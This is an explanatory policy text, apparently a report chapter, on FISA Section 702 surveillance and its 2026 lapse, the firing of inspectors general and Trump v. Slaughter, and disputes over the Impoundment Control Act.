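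Each part of Bush's program eventually got the approval of a judge or Congress.

| What the NSA collected from 2001 | Who approved it later | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet records in bulk | FISA Court, July 2004 | The NSA ended the program in 2011 |
| Phone records in bulk | FISA Court, May 2006 | Congress ended it in 2015 |
| Content of international calls and emails | FISA Court, January 2007; Congress, 2007 and 2008 | It continues in a broader form under Section 702 |

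### How an American's email ends up in the files

Under Section 702, the FISA Court approves a surveillance program rather than individual targets. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification with rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the agencies collect. A judge checks whether the rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and can approve the surveillance for up to a year.

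Suppose an engineer in Ohio emails a supplier in Istanbul about machine parts, and an NSA analyst thinks the supplier may know something about weapons smuggling. Because the supplier is a foreigner living abroad, the analyst can target the supplier's email address without asking a judge. The supplier's messages only have to be likely to contain foreign intelligence, even if the supplier is not a spy or a suspect. The government then directs the supplier's American email company to hand over messages sent to and from that address, including the engineer's.

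The engineer was never a target, so officials call this "incidental" collection. House Intelligence Committee Democrats, in a fact sheet supporting the law, point out that it can happen only when a foreign target is talking to or about an American. But there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The agencies have never published an estimate of how many Americans' messages they collect this way.

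The NSA can generally keep the engineer's email for five years. If the supplier matters to an open FBI national security investigation, the FBI gets a copy too. Later, an FBI agent looking into the engineer searches the database for the engineer's address. The agent needs a factual reason to expect foreign intelligence in the results and, since 2024, the approval of a supervisor or a lawyer. The agent does not need a judge's approval, although getting the same email directly from the engineer's provider would normally have required showing a court probable cause.

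Most of the argument in Congress is about this last step. Critics call it a "backdoor search" and want the government to get a warrant first. Supporters answer that the government obtained the email lawfully and is only looking through its own files. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares complaints about "warrantless" surveillance to complaints about an "unlicensed" microwave oven, since the law doesn't require a warrant for the surveillance or a license for the oven. This comparison assumes that the Fourth Amendment doesn't require a warrant either, which is the constitutional question in dispute.

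According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, a federal judge ruled in February 2025 that the government must establish probable cause before searching Section 702 data for a US person, unless a recognized exception applies. No court had reached that conclusion before. The case concerned Agron Hasbajrami, a New York resident convicted of trying to support terrorists, and it went back to the appeals court after the ruling.

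### Phone records, Snowden and standing

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the FBI ask the FISA Court for business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the government persuaded the court that Section 215 covered the records of nearly every phone call in the United States. It argued that the records included terrorists' calls and that the NSA could find them only by having the whole set. The records showed numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone said. No FISA Court judge wrote a full opinion explaining why the program was legal until August 2013, after the public had learned of it.

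Before then, secrecy made it very hard to challenge either program in court. Amnesty International and a group of lawyers and journalists sued over Section 702 on the day Bush signed it. They argued that they regularly talked to the kind of people the NSA would target, and that some were already paying to fly abroad to meet sources in person. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in February 2013 that they lacked standing. The majority held that the harm had to be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs were only guessing that the government would target their contacts and intercept their conversations. It also held that the travel costs didn't give them standing, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that might never happen.

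The government had told the Court that someone could still challenge the law, because prosecutors had to notify defendants when they used evidence obtained under it. It then emerged that prosecutors had not been giving this notice for evidence from Section 702. They began later in 2013, and Hasbajrami learned about the surveillance only after he had pleaded guilty and gone to prison.

In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, adding, "not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false but could not say so because the program was classified. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, then gave thousands of secret documents to journalists. On June 5 the Guardian published a FISA Court order requiring a branch of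 the phone company Verizon to hand over all its call records every day. Stories about Section 702 followed the next day.

The Verizon order gave the American Civil Liberties Union standing to challenge the phone program because, as a Verizon customer, it could show that the NSA had its records. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection. By then a federal privacy board had also found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to the investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States.

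Section 215 expired on June 1, 2015, after Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, failed to get the votes to extend it unchanged. The next day the Senate passed the USA Freedom Act by 67 to 32, and Barack Obama signed it. Under the act, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could get only those connected to a particular number or other specific search term. The act also required the FISA Court to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side in important cases, unless the judges thought this inappropriate. The government had to publish the court's significant opinions, with secret parts removed. The NSA gave up the reduced phone program a few years later, after technical problems caused it to receive records it was not entitled to have.

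### What the FISA Court found

The best evidence of misuse comes from the FISA Court's own opinions, most of which the government published years later.

| Date of ruling | Subject | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| May 2002 | Individual FISA orders | The government had admitted errors in about 75 applications |
| March 2009 | Phone records | Of 17,835 numbers on an NSA alert list, only 1,935 met the court's standard |
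| October 2011 | Section 702 | The NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year |
| April 2022 | Section 702 | The FBI had run more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules |

In the 2009 ruling, Judge Reggie Walton wrote that a central privacy rule of the phone program "has never functioned effectively". For the next several months, the NSA needed the court's permission for nearly every search. In 2011, Judge John Bates complained that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program for the third time in under three years. He found parts of the collection unconstitutional, and the NSA changed its procedures and later deleted the affected data.

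The FBI improperly searched a database of intercepted messages for people arrested during protests over the police killing of George Floyd and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. These searches are uncomfortably close to what the Church Committee described. But this time Justice Department auditors found many of the searches and reported them to a judge, whereas it took a Senate investigation to expose the NSA's watch lists of the 1960s.

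The FBI's searches for Americans fell sharply from nearly 3 million in 2021, though a single investigation of Russian hacking accounted for well over half of that total. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, lists 119,383 searches in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Much of the early drop came from simple changes, such as making agents choose to include Section 702 data in a search. The system had previously included it by default, so agents had often searched it by accident.

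These totals may be too low. Goitein, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice who favors a warrant requirement, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the real number could be much higher (Goitein 2026). Even an accurate total would not show how many of the remaining searches were proper.

Ordinary FISA orders have had problems too. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had considered the applications without an opposing lawyer who could have pointed out the errors.

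Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. An amendment requiring a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212. The act made many of the FBI's internal rules law and mostly banned searches that only look for evidence of a crime. But it also widened the range of companies that the government can force to help, and it allowed the program to be used against international drug trafficking, which ODNI reports the FISA Court has since approved.

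### A license to spy, or a set of limits?

Some critics think that FISA has mostly served to make surveillance respectable. From 1979 to 2006, the government made 22,990 applications to the FISA court, which rejected five. The court also accepted the theory that every phone record in the country was relevant to terrorism, but the first ordinary appeals court to decide the question found that theory unpersuasive. After a president violated FISA outright, Congress authorized much of what he had done.

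The court's high approval rate is weaker evidence of lax review than it seems. Judges rarely refuse ordinary criminal wiretaps either, and government lawyers tend to withdraw or rewrite an application when the court signals that it will fail. Walton counted the changes to applications over three months in 2013 and found that the court had required substantive ones in about a quarter of cases. The phone records ruling is harder to defend. The judges had to settle a major legal question after hearing only the government's side, and they got it wrong for years. Congress responded sensibly in 2015 by adding outside lawyers.

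Defenders of FISA can point out that before it, no statute limited the NSA's interception of signals, so there were no applications to count and no judge to review them. Goldsmith and Comey could also cite FISA when they objected in 2004, and their case would have been much weaker without it. Nothing revealed since 1978 resembles the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King, although a similar campaign could have stayed hidden because of secrecy.

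FISA seems to have limited whom the government singles out inside the United States fairly well, but it has done poorly at limiting how much the government collects. The 1978 rules were written for cases in which an agent named a person and a judge reviewed the evidence. Bulk collection of phone records and Section 702 removed that step, and the protections shifted to what officials do with the data afterwards. Those later rules depend heavily on the agencies reporting their own mistakes. The agencies have done this often enough to produce the court's findings, but usually after the violations had gone on for months or years.

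### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has always given Section 702 a sunset, a date on which it expires without a new law. Congress has generally changed the program only when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The latest sunset was April 20, 2026. Congress could not agree on a long renewal, so it passed short extensions. To get a 45-day extension, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to Senator Wyden's demand that the government declassify a secret FISA Court opinion within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The leaders asked for the court's March 2026 ruling on Section 702, but the government had not published it by December.

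In 2024 Trump urged Congress to "KILL FISA", complaining that the government had used it against him. But by June 2026 he was arguing that the military "desperately needs FISA 702", in a statement quoted in *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), from the Senate Republican Leader's office. The government also argues that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the Section 702 program, according to Michigan Public (2026).

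Trump then made renewal harder by choosing Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with little relevant experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to extend Section 702 while Pulte was in the job. Their concern was reasonable, since the director helps run the program. Bullis' *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (2026) reports that some Republicans also opposed renewal, and that seven Republican senators voted to block debate on a bipartisan deal. On June 11 the House rejected another short extension by 198 to 218, with 19 Republicans and nearly all Democrats against it. Trump announced a permanent nominee, Jay Clayton, after the votes, but Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, still said "Pulte has to go", according to the Associated Press' *Spy law on track to lapse after Congress fails to act* (2026).

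Section 702 expired at the end of June 12, for the first time since Congress created it in 2008. The surveillance continued because Congress had included a transition rule that keeps any order in force on the last day valid until its own expiry date. The FISA Court had approved a new one-year certification in March, a few weeks before the original deadline, and the Brennan Center calculates that it runs until March 17, 2027. Until then, companies must still hand over messages, and the law still protects them from lawsuits for doing so. The FISA Court settled a similar question in 2008, when it ruled that an internet company had to obey an order issued before the Protect America Act expired.

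The sunset still shifted power in Congress toward opponents of Section 702, because a president cannot veto a law's expiry. They only had to stop a new law from passing, whereas opponents of the Iran war would need two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Supporters of Section 702 now need majorities in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate, to bring it back. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to achieving real reform.

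But a sunset is a crude tool. The transition rule gave the agencies nine more months, and the executive branch can get nearly a full year by renewing its certification just before a deadline. The expiry also repealed the rest of that part of FISA, including the 2008 rules that required court orders for targeting Americans abroad. A dispute over an appointment partly caused the lapse, so it is weak evidence that Congress had turned against the surveillance. In 2015, by contrast, a bill to replace the phone program was ready, the public knew what the NSA had been doing, and there was little evidence that the program worked. Under those conditions, the deadline forced a reform within a day.

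Supporters have since tried to renew Section 702 before the new Congress, with its Democratic majorities, meets in January. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wants to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The leading Democrats on the intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, are also pushing to renew it this year. Himes is in line to chair the House committee in January but argued that Congress should act sooner because otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

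On November 12, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defense bill. They want a proper debate and a rule requiring a warrant or other court order to search for Americans' messages. One of them, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, would rather lose the program than renew it without a warrant rule, a position Guariglia (2026) argued for in June in *The 702 Ultimatum*. As of November 18, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the bill, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4, reports no decision since.

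If Congress does nothing by March 17, the government will generally have to go back to the 1978 rules and get a separate court order for each target of surveillance inside the United States. It could hardly do this for 350,000 people, many of whom are not agents of any foreign power. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking that the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, "if necessary", authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order could cover some overseas collection, which FISA mostly does not regulate. But if it authorized wiretapping inside the United States without the court, it would conflict with the "exclusive means" clause that Yoo set aside in 2001.

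## How do inspectors general check the executive, and what happens when a president fires them?

The FISA Court approved all four of the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page. The Justice Department's inspector general later found errors in them by going through the FBI's own files. Judges and congressional committees mostly depend on an agency to hand over its records, while an inspector general works inside the agency, with a staff of auditors and investigators and a legal right to see those records. But the president runs these agencies and can fire many of their inspectors general.

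### Powers and limits

Congress has created posts by law for more than 70 federal inspectors general. The president appoints 36 of them with the Senate's consent, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning research group. The president must choose these 36 "solely on the basis of integrity and demonstrated ability". The heads of smaller agencies appoint most of the others. Congress left the Justice and Treasury departments out of the 1978 law and added them ten years later.

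An inspector general can start an investigation without anyone's permission and can subpoena documents from outsiders such as contractors. The 1978 act forbids blocking an inspector's work, including these subpoenas, as NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* notes. Congress has made exceptions for a few departments, including Defense and Justice, whose heads can halt an inquiry into certain sensitive matters if they tell Congress why.

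Inspectors general report to both the agency's head and Congress, on a timetable described in *Oversight diminished* (2026) by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. Every six months, the inspector general gives the agency's head a report on the problems the office found and the recommendations the agency has not carried out. The head may not edit the report and must send it to Congress within 30 days, then make it public within another 60. If an inspector general finds something especially serious, the head must send the report to Congress within seven days.

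Inspectors general depend on other people to act on their reports, because they can't order an agency to do anything, block a decision or prosecute anyone. After an audit, the agency has to respond formally to each finding, but it can reject the advice. If investigators find evidence of a crime, they send it to the Justice Department, which decides whether to bring charges.

In 2006 Congress told the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to review the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand phone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. Fine reported in March 2007 that agents had also sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters" covering about 3,000 phone numbers. In the letters, agents cited an emergency and often promised that a subpoena would follow, but in many cases there was no emergency and nobody had asked for a subpoena. The FBI banned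 the letters that month and set up a new office to check its compliance with the law.

Seven years later, the inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) investigated a hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, that was hiding how long patients waited. In a sample of 226 veterans, the average wait for a first primary care appointment was 115 days, while the hospital had reported 24. At least 1,700 veterans who were waiting were not on the official list. VA Secretary Eric Shinseki resigned two days after the interim report, and that summer Congress passed a law letting more veterans see private doctors. The office did this work under an acting head, because President Obama left the top job vacant for more than two years.

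The Inspector General Act gives inspectors general access to "all" records, but in 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised that the Justice Department could withhold some wiretap, grand jury and credit records from its own inspector general. Congress overrode that advice in 2016.

### From Reagan's purge to the rule of 2022

Ronald Reagan fired every sitting inspector general, about fifteen people, on the day he took office in January 1981. His press secretary said Reagan wanted replacements who were meaner than junkyard dogs. Members of both parties protested that the posts were supposed to be nonpartisan, and Reagan reappointed about a third of those he had fired as inspectors general. George H. W. Bush asked for the inspectors' resignations in 1989 and backed down after similar complaints. After that, new presidents generally kept the inspectors they inherited, but no law required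 them to.

In 2007 the House voted to give inspectors general fixed terms and let presidents remove them only for specified causes. The final law, the Inspector General Reform Act of 2008, dropped those protections and instead required the president to give Congress written reasons 30 days before a removal. The notice was meant to give Congress time to object, or at least to ask what the inspector had been working on.

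Obama tested the rule within months. In June 2009 he removed Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of the agency that runs AmeriCorps, and told Congress only that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in him. The White House put Walpin on leave at once, so he could not use the 30-day notice period to finish his work. The White House gave more specific reasons after senators complained, and Walpin's lawsuit failed.

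Trump used the same phrase in April 2020 when he removed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general. Atkinson had told Congress about the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. In May, Trump removed Steve Linick, the State Department's inspector general, at the request of Secretary of State Mike Pompeo. Linick was investigating whether Pompeo had used staff for personal errands. Trump also replaced or moved to replace three acting inspectors general that spring. One was Christi Grimm at the health department, whose office had just reported that hospitals were short of supplies for treating COVID-19.

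Congress responded in December 2022 with an amendment attached to the annual defense bill. A 2021 House bill would have let presidents remove inspectors general only for cause, but the amendment again required only that the president give notice and reasons.

| Law | What the president had to do | How a president could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 act | Tell both chambers the reasons | Fire first and explain later |
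| 2008 amendment | Give written reasons 30 days ahead | Cite lost confidence, and put the inspector on leave for the 30 days |
| 2022 amendment | Give "detailed and case-specific reasons" 30 days ahead; limit the use of leave; choose acting replacements from inspectors' offices | Ignore the rule, since the act sets no penalty |

### The firings of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general. They learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings. Trump gave Congress no notice and no specific reasons, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, which tracks the lawsuit that followed. He had now removed the inspectors general of 11 of the 13 Cabinet departments that the Partnership for Public Service counted.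 In February he fired Paul Martin, the inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID, a day after Martin's office warned about the effects of dismantling the agency.

*Undoing Accountability* (2026), by the progressive advocacy group Public Citizen, calculates that Trump has removed more inspectors general than all other presidents combined. Reagan's purge accounts for nearly all of the removals by other presidents, though, so the number alone does not set Trump apart. Reagan broke no rule about notice and later took back some of the inspectors he had fired. Trump reinstated nobody, and he broke a notice rule that Congress had tightened two years earlier, largely because of his own conduct.

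The leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, wrote to Trump asking for the notice and reasons he had not given. They had received no answer by September, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. By then the Senate had confirmed one of the replacements. Without a lawsuit or a veto override, senators could have refused to consider any nominee until Trump explained the firings.

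Eight of the inspectors sued in February 2025, including Grimm, whom the Senate had confirmed to the permanent job after Trump's first attempt to replace her. According to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al* (2025), the government replied that the act did not make a president wait 30 days after telling Congress before firing an inspector. The government also argued that such limits violate the president's constitutional power to dismiss officials. Eric Soskin, the Transportation Department inspector Trump had fired the same night, filed a brief supporting the government.

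In a ruling on September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that "President Trump violated the IGA [Inspector General Act]. That much is obvious," but she refused to reinstate the inspectors. Courts normally order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning an injury that money cannot make good later. The inspectors did not dispute that the president could remove them. In Reyes's view, they had lost only the 30 days they would have served if Trump had given the required notice, and if they returned, he could immediately give notice and remove them 30 days later. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* quotes her description of the missing notice as "a statutory violation, not a structural breach".

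Reyes was probably right about the inspectors' own injury. But the 30 days' notice was mainly for Congress's benefit, and Congress was not a party to the case. As with the War Powers Resolution, the people who could get into court were not the ones the rule was meant to inform. At a hearing in March, Reyes had said she was uncomfortable with letting a president break the law without consequence, but her ruling left Trump facing, at most, a claim for lost pay.

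Reyes put off even that question, pausing the case until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). She wrote that the precedents allowing limits on removal stood "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice", according to Law & Crime. In July 2026, after the Court ruled, she told both sides to prepare requests to decide the case without a trial and to meet with her in late August. The lawsuit was then still open, a year and a half after the firings, and the inspectors had won nothing.

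### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changes

The FTC case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner whom Trump fired in March 2025. The law let a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump did not accuse her of any of these. The Supreme Court had upheld that law in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but it overruled that decision by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

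Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president. He argued that officials who use that power on the president's behalf must answer to the president, which they do only if the president can fire them at will. Otherwise, in his view, voters would have nobody to hold responsible for what those officials do. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent objected that the Constitution does not mention firing officials and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be different. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

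The ruling took no existing protection away from inspectors general, because Congress never limited a president's grounds for firing them. But it makes the stronger protection that the House voted for in 2007 much harder to defend. Supporters could still argue that inspectors only investigate and recommend, whereas the Court tied executive power to carrying out Congress's commands "against private parties". But inspectors' agents also subpoena companies and make arrests, which weakens this argument.

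The rule about notice and reasons is easier to defend legally, because a president who has to explain a firing can still go through with it. The 30-day wait looks more vulnerable, because the president has to keep an official he wants gone for that month, and Roberts wrote that the other two branches may not force subordinates on a president "with whom he cannot work". The Court also did not decide whether a president can directly fire lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint, which may matter for the inspectors at smaller agencies.

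### The offices in 2026

The Partnership for Public Service found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports in the six months to March 2026 than its average for 2020 to 2024. At the Education Department, audits fell by 66 percent. By the end of May, the average office had lost more than 19 percent of its staff since December 2024, a reduction the administration had not expected to reach until the autumn of 2027.

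| Inspector general's office | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |
| Average Cabinet department | −19% | −25% |

These figures count reports but don't measure their quality. Two departments issued more audits than before, and a 43-day government shutdown during the six months probably delayed some work. But the shutdown cannot easily explain why the three offices that lost the most staff also had the steepest falls in investigations. The Partnership points out that most investigations are optional, so a shrinking office tends to cut them first. Before the decline, the four offices with the largest drops in reporting had recorded 200 arrests and 189 convictions in half a year.

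Congress did not order these cuts. It rejected many of the agency funding cuts Trump requested for fiscal 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), and on average it has not cut the inspectors' budgets. The administration can still shrink an office by leaving jobs empty or paying people to leave, as the Partnership for Public Service's earlier study, *Weakening the watchdogs*, warned. The study found that the five offices facing the deepest combined cuts were ones whose inspectors had been fired by Trump or had left at the start of his term.

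The content of the remaining reports may matter more than their number. In August 2026 NOTUS, a Washington news site, published an investigation based partly on interviews with 11 current and former staff members. The VA's new inspector general, Cheryl Mason, was previously a senior adviser to the secretary she now oversees. She ended the office's public early warnings after the secretary's staff complained that they were distracting. Drafts of one report show that she also cut passages about the loss of primary care doctors. Employees said Mason told them the subject was outside the report's scope. She told NOTUS that she passes the secretary's concerns on to her staff but makes the final decisions herself.

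The Labor Department's new inspector general is Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman. According to NOTUS, almost as soon as he arrived he fired his office's head of investigations, who had been leading an inquiry into the labor secretary. The secretary has since stepped down. In the summer of 2026, D'Esposito appeared at a campaign event with Trump and told the audience to "vote every Republican you can find". He did not respond to NOTUS's questions.

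Some inspectors general still object when their departments obstruct them. René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, complained in 2025 of "unreasonable denials and delays" when her office asked for records about staff cuts, and Trump soon replaced her. He could do so legally because her replacement already worked in an inspector general's office. At the Department of Homeland Security, Joseph Cuffari, who kept his job after the January 2025 firings, told Congress in March 2026 that the department's "intransigence is impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications". Department officials had delayed or refused his office's requests more than 20 times in six months, sometimes citing only "management preference".

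The administration has also targeted the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which connects these offices. Congress created the council in 2008 to set standards, train staff and investigate inspectors accused of misconduct. Its members fund most of it from their own budgets, and it began fiscal 2025 with $23.8 million. But the council can't spend the money until the White House budget office releases it. In September 2025 the council told Congress that the budget office had decided to release nothing for the coming year. CREW, an ethics group that has often sued the Trump administration, calls this unlawful in *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* and reports that the council could not operate without the money. The council was working again by the following spring, when it responded to a critical audit.

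That audit, GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), found problems in how the council polices its own members. Between October 2020 and March 2025, its Integrity Committee received 16,245 complaints and completed 15 investigations. GAO examined five of those investigations, and each took at least 427 days, though the law sets a limit of 150. The committee's final reports sometimes departed from the investigators' conclusions without a detailed explanation. Almost all of this happened before the 2025 firings, so the findings provide little evidence about the effect of Trump's actions. GAO made eight recommendations for fixing the process, and the council accepted them.

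House Republicans went further and proposed abolishing the council. Before the August recess, the House Oversight Committee approved a bill to do so and give many of the council's duties to the White House budget office, which had withheld its money. John Roth, a former Homeland Security inspector general, argues in Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* (2026) that inspectors need an organization of their peers to stay independent. He cites the dispute over the OLC's 2015 opinion as a time when the council's united voice helped. The bill will die if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and a Democratic House is unlikely to revive it.

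### Whom should a watchdog answer to?

The White House described the fired inspectors as "rogue, partisan bureaucrats who have weaponized the justice system against their political enemies". But Trump himself had appointed two of them, Soskin and the Interior Department's inspector, Mark Greenblatt, in his first term, and the dismissal email contained no accusations.

Roberts's reasoning gives the administration a better argument. Inspectors general can obtain private records, damage reputations and refer people to prosecutors. If the president could not remove them, voters would have little way to correct an inspector who abused those powers, and GAO's findings suggest that the inspectors' own council is too slow to do it. Brian Harrison, the acting inspector at the housing department, made a related point about management when he told staff that Congress meant an inspector to be "the strong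 right arm of the secretary" and that independence should reduce friction. The phrase goes back to a Senate committee's report on the 1978 bill, but the committee also expected the inspector to stay independent while helping the agency's head.

Greenblatt compares inspectors to umpires and told NOTUS that the administration has "co-opted the umpire". Critics like him can accept that a president may fire an inspector, but they object to firing inspectors without explanation and then choosing replacements with close ties to the officials they are supposed to examine. Their case seems stronger on this point, because an argument for presidential control supports the power to fire but is not a reason to withhold the explanation from Congress. Roberts wanted the public to know whom to blame, and a president who has to explain a firing is easier to hold responsible for it.

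### Possible repairs

Greenblatt hopes Reyes's finding will lead Congress to protect inspectors better. *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a panel of former leaders of the inspectors' council recommended ways to reform the council. The Partnership wants Congress to keep funding the inspectors' offices and make the administration account for the missing staff and reports.

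After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't stop a president from firing an inspector general, but it can attach consequences to the firing. It could, for example, amend the act to give several months' pay to an inspector fired without notice. William Humphrey's heirs won his back pay in the 1935 case, even though he had died and could not be reinstated. But money alone is unlikely to deter a president. The Senate has more leverage, because the Court left the Senate's power over appointments intact. It could refuse to confirm a successor until the president explains the removal, or reject nominees who come straight from the department they would investigate. The president could then leave an acting inspector in place, but under the 2022 amendment that person would have to come from an inspector general's office.

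Another option is to rely more on GAO, whose head the president can't fire because the office belongs to Congress. Unlike an inspector general, though, GAO works from outside the agencies and needs them to cooperate. NOTUS has reported that some agencies refuse to answer GAO when Democratic members requested the inquiry, and a GAO employee said the office had not started "a couple jobs" in 2025 because they would have produced no results. From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees in both chambers and will be able to back such requests with subpoenas.

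## Do laws like these restrain presidents at all?

Unlike any inspector general, GAO can sue the executive branch for refusing to spend money that Congress has provided. This power comes from the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. That act, the National Emergencies Act, the independent counsel law and the Privacy Act also help to show how far such laws restrain presidents. Since 2025, disputes connected with three of these four laws have reached the Supreme Court.

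### Withholding money

*Executive Accountability Legislation from Watergate to Trump—and Beyond* (Wehle and Garrity, 2021) reports that Nixon withheld, or "impounded", between 17 and 20 percent of the money Congress provided each year from 1971 to 1974. States, organizations and individuals filed more than 60 lawsuits to make him spend it, as Justice Elena Kagan recounts in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). Judges consistently rejected his claim that the Constitution let him hold the money back, and his budget director acknowledged that the lawsuits had helped change Nixon's mind. Nixon was therefore already backing down when Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act.

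The act treats delays and cancellations differently, as GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains. A president can delay spending for a few reasons, such as savings from greater efficiency, but not past the end of the fiscal year. To cancel spending, the president sends Congress a "special message" and can hold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. The president must then release the money unless Congress has passed a law approving the cancellation. If the president doesn't release it, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, can report this to Congress and then sue.

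The original act let presidents delay spending for almost any reason, but either chamber of Congress could overrule a delay by a simple vote. *Chadha* invalidated that veto. In 1987 a federal appeals court also struck down the president's power to delay spending for policy reasons, because Congress would not have granted that power without the veto. Such a ruling was unusual after *Chadha*. Congress wrote the ban on policy delays into the act later that year.

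In 2019 Trump's budget office withheld military aid to Ukraine without formally notifying Congress. GAO found the following January that this violated the Impoundment Control Act. By then the House had impeached Trump over his dealings with Ukraine, and the Senate later acquitted him.

Since 2025, Trump has used a more open method. On August 28 of that year, he asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire on September 30, well before the 45 days were up. No president had tried this move, called a "pocket rescission", for nearly 50 years, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending approved by Congress* (Freking, 2026). Aid groups were already in court over the money, and a judge ordered the government to commit it. On September 26, the Supreme Court suspended that order for $4 billion of the aid, which expired four days later. The Court's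 preliminary view was that the act probably prevents private groups from suing under the general law on agency conduct.

Kagan objected that the act expressly leaves alone the "claims or defenses of any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". She added that a month earlier the administration had told the D.C. Circuit the opposite, that private groups could bring such suits. In that court's *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025), the majority first ruled that the comptroller general was the one who could sue, then deleted the passage on the day Trump sent his message.

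On September 25, 2026, with five days left in the fiscal year and the House away until after the election, Trump again cancelled funding, this time about $810 million for domestic programs, including services for immigrants. GAO's general counsel told Congress in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that the president "may not force the expiration" of money in this way. The National Urban League and several local housing groups sued over $56 million of the cancelled money, according to Roll Call's *Housing groups challenge Trump funding clawback* (2026). GAO did not go to court over the earlier cancellations, and at the end of September the case over the 2025 aid was still waiting for an appeals court. Senate Republican leader John Thune said he expected the courts to have the final word.

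The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* notes that no court has ruled that a pocket rescission is legal. The administration argued that private lawsuits would interrupt a dialogue between the president and Congress, but the paper rightly points out that such a dialogue is hard when the House has gone home. Still, the tactic doesn't need a favorable ruling, since it works whenever the funds expire before the case ends.

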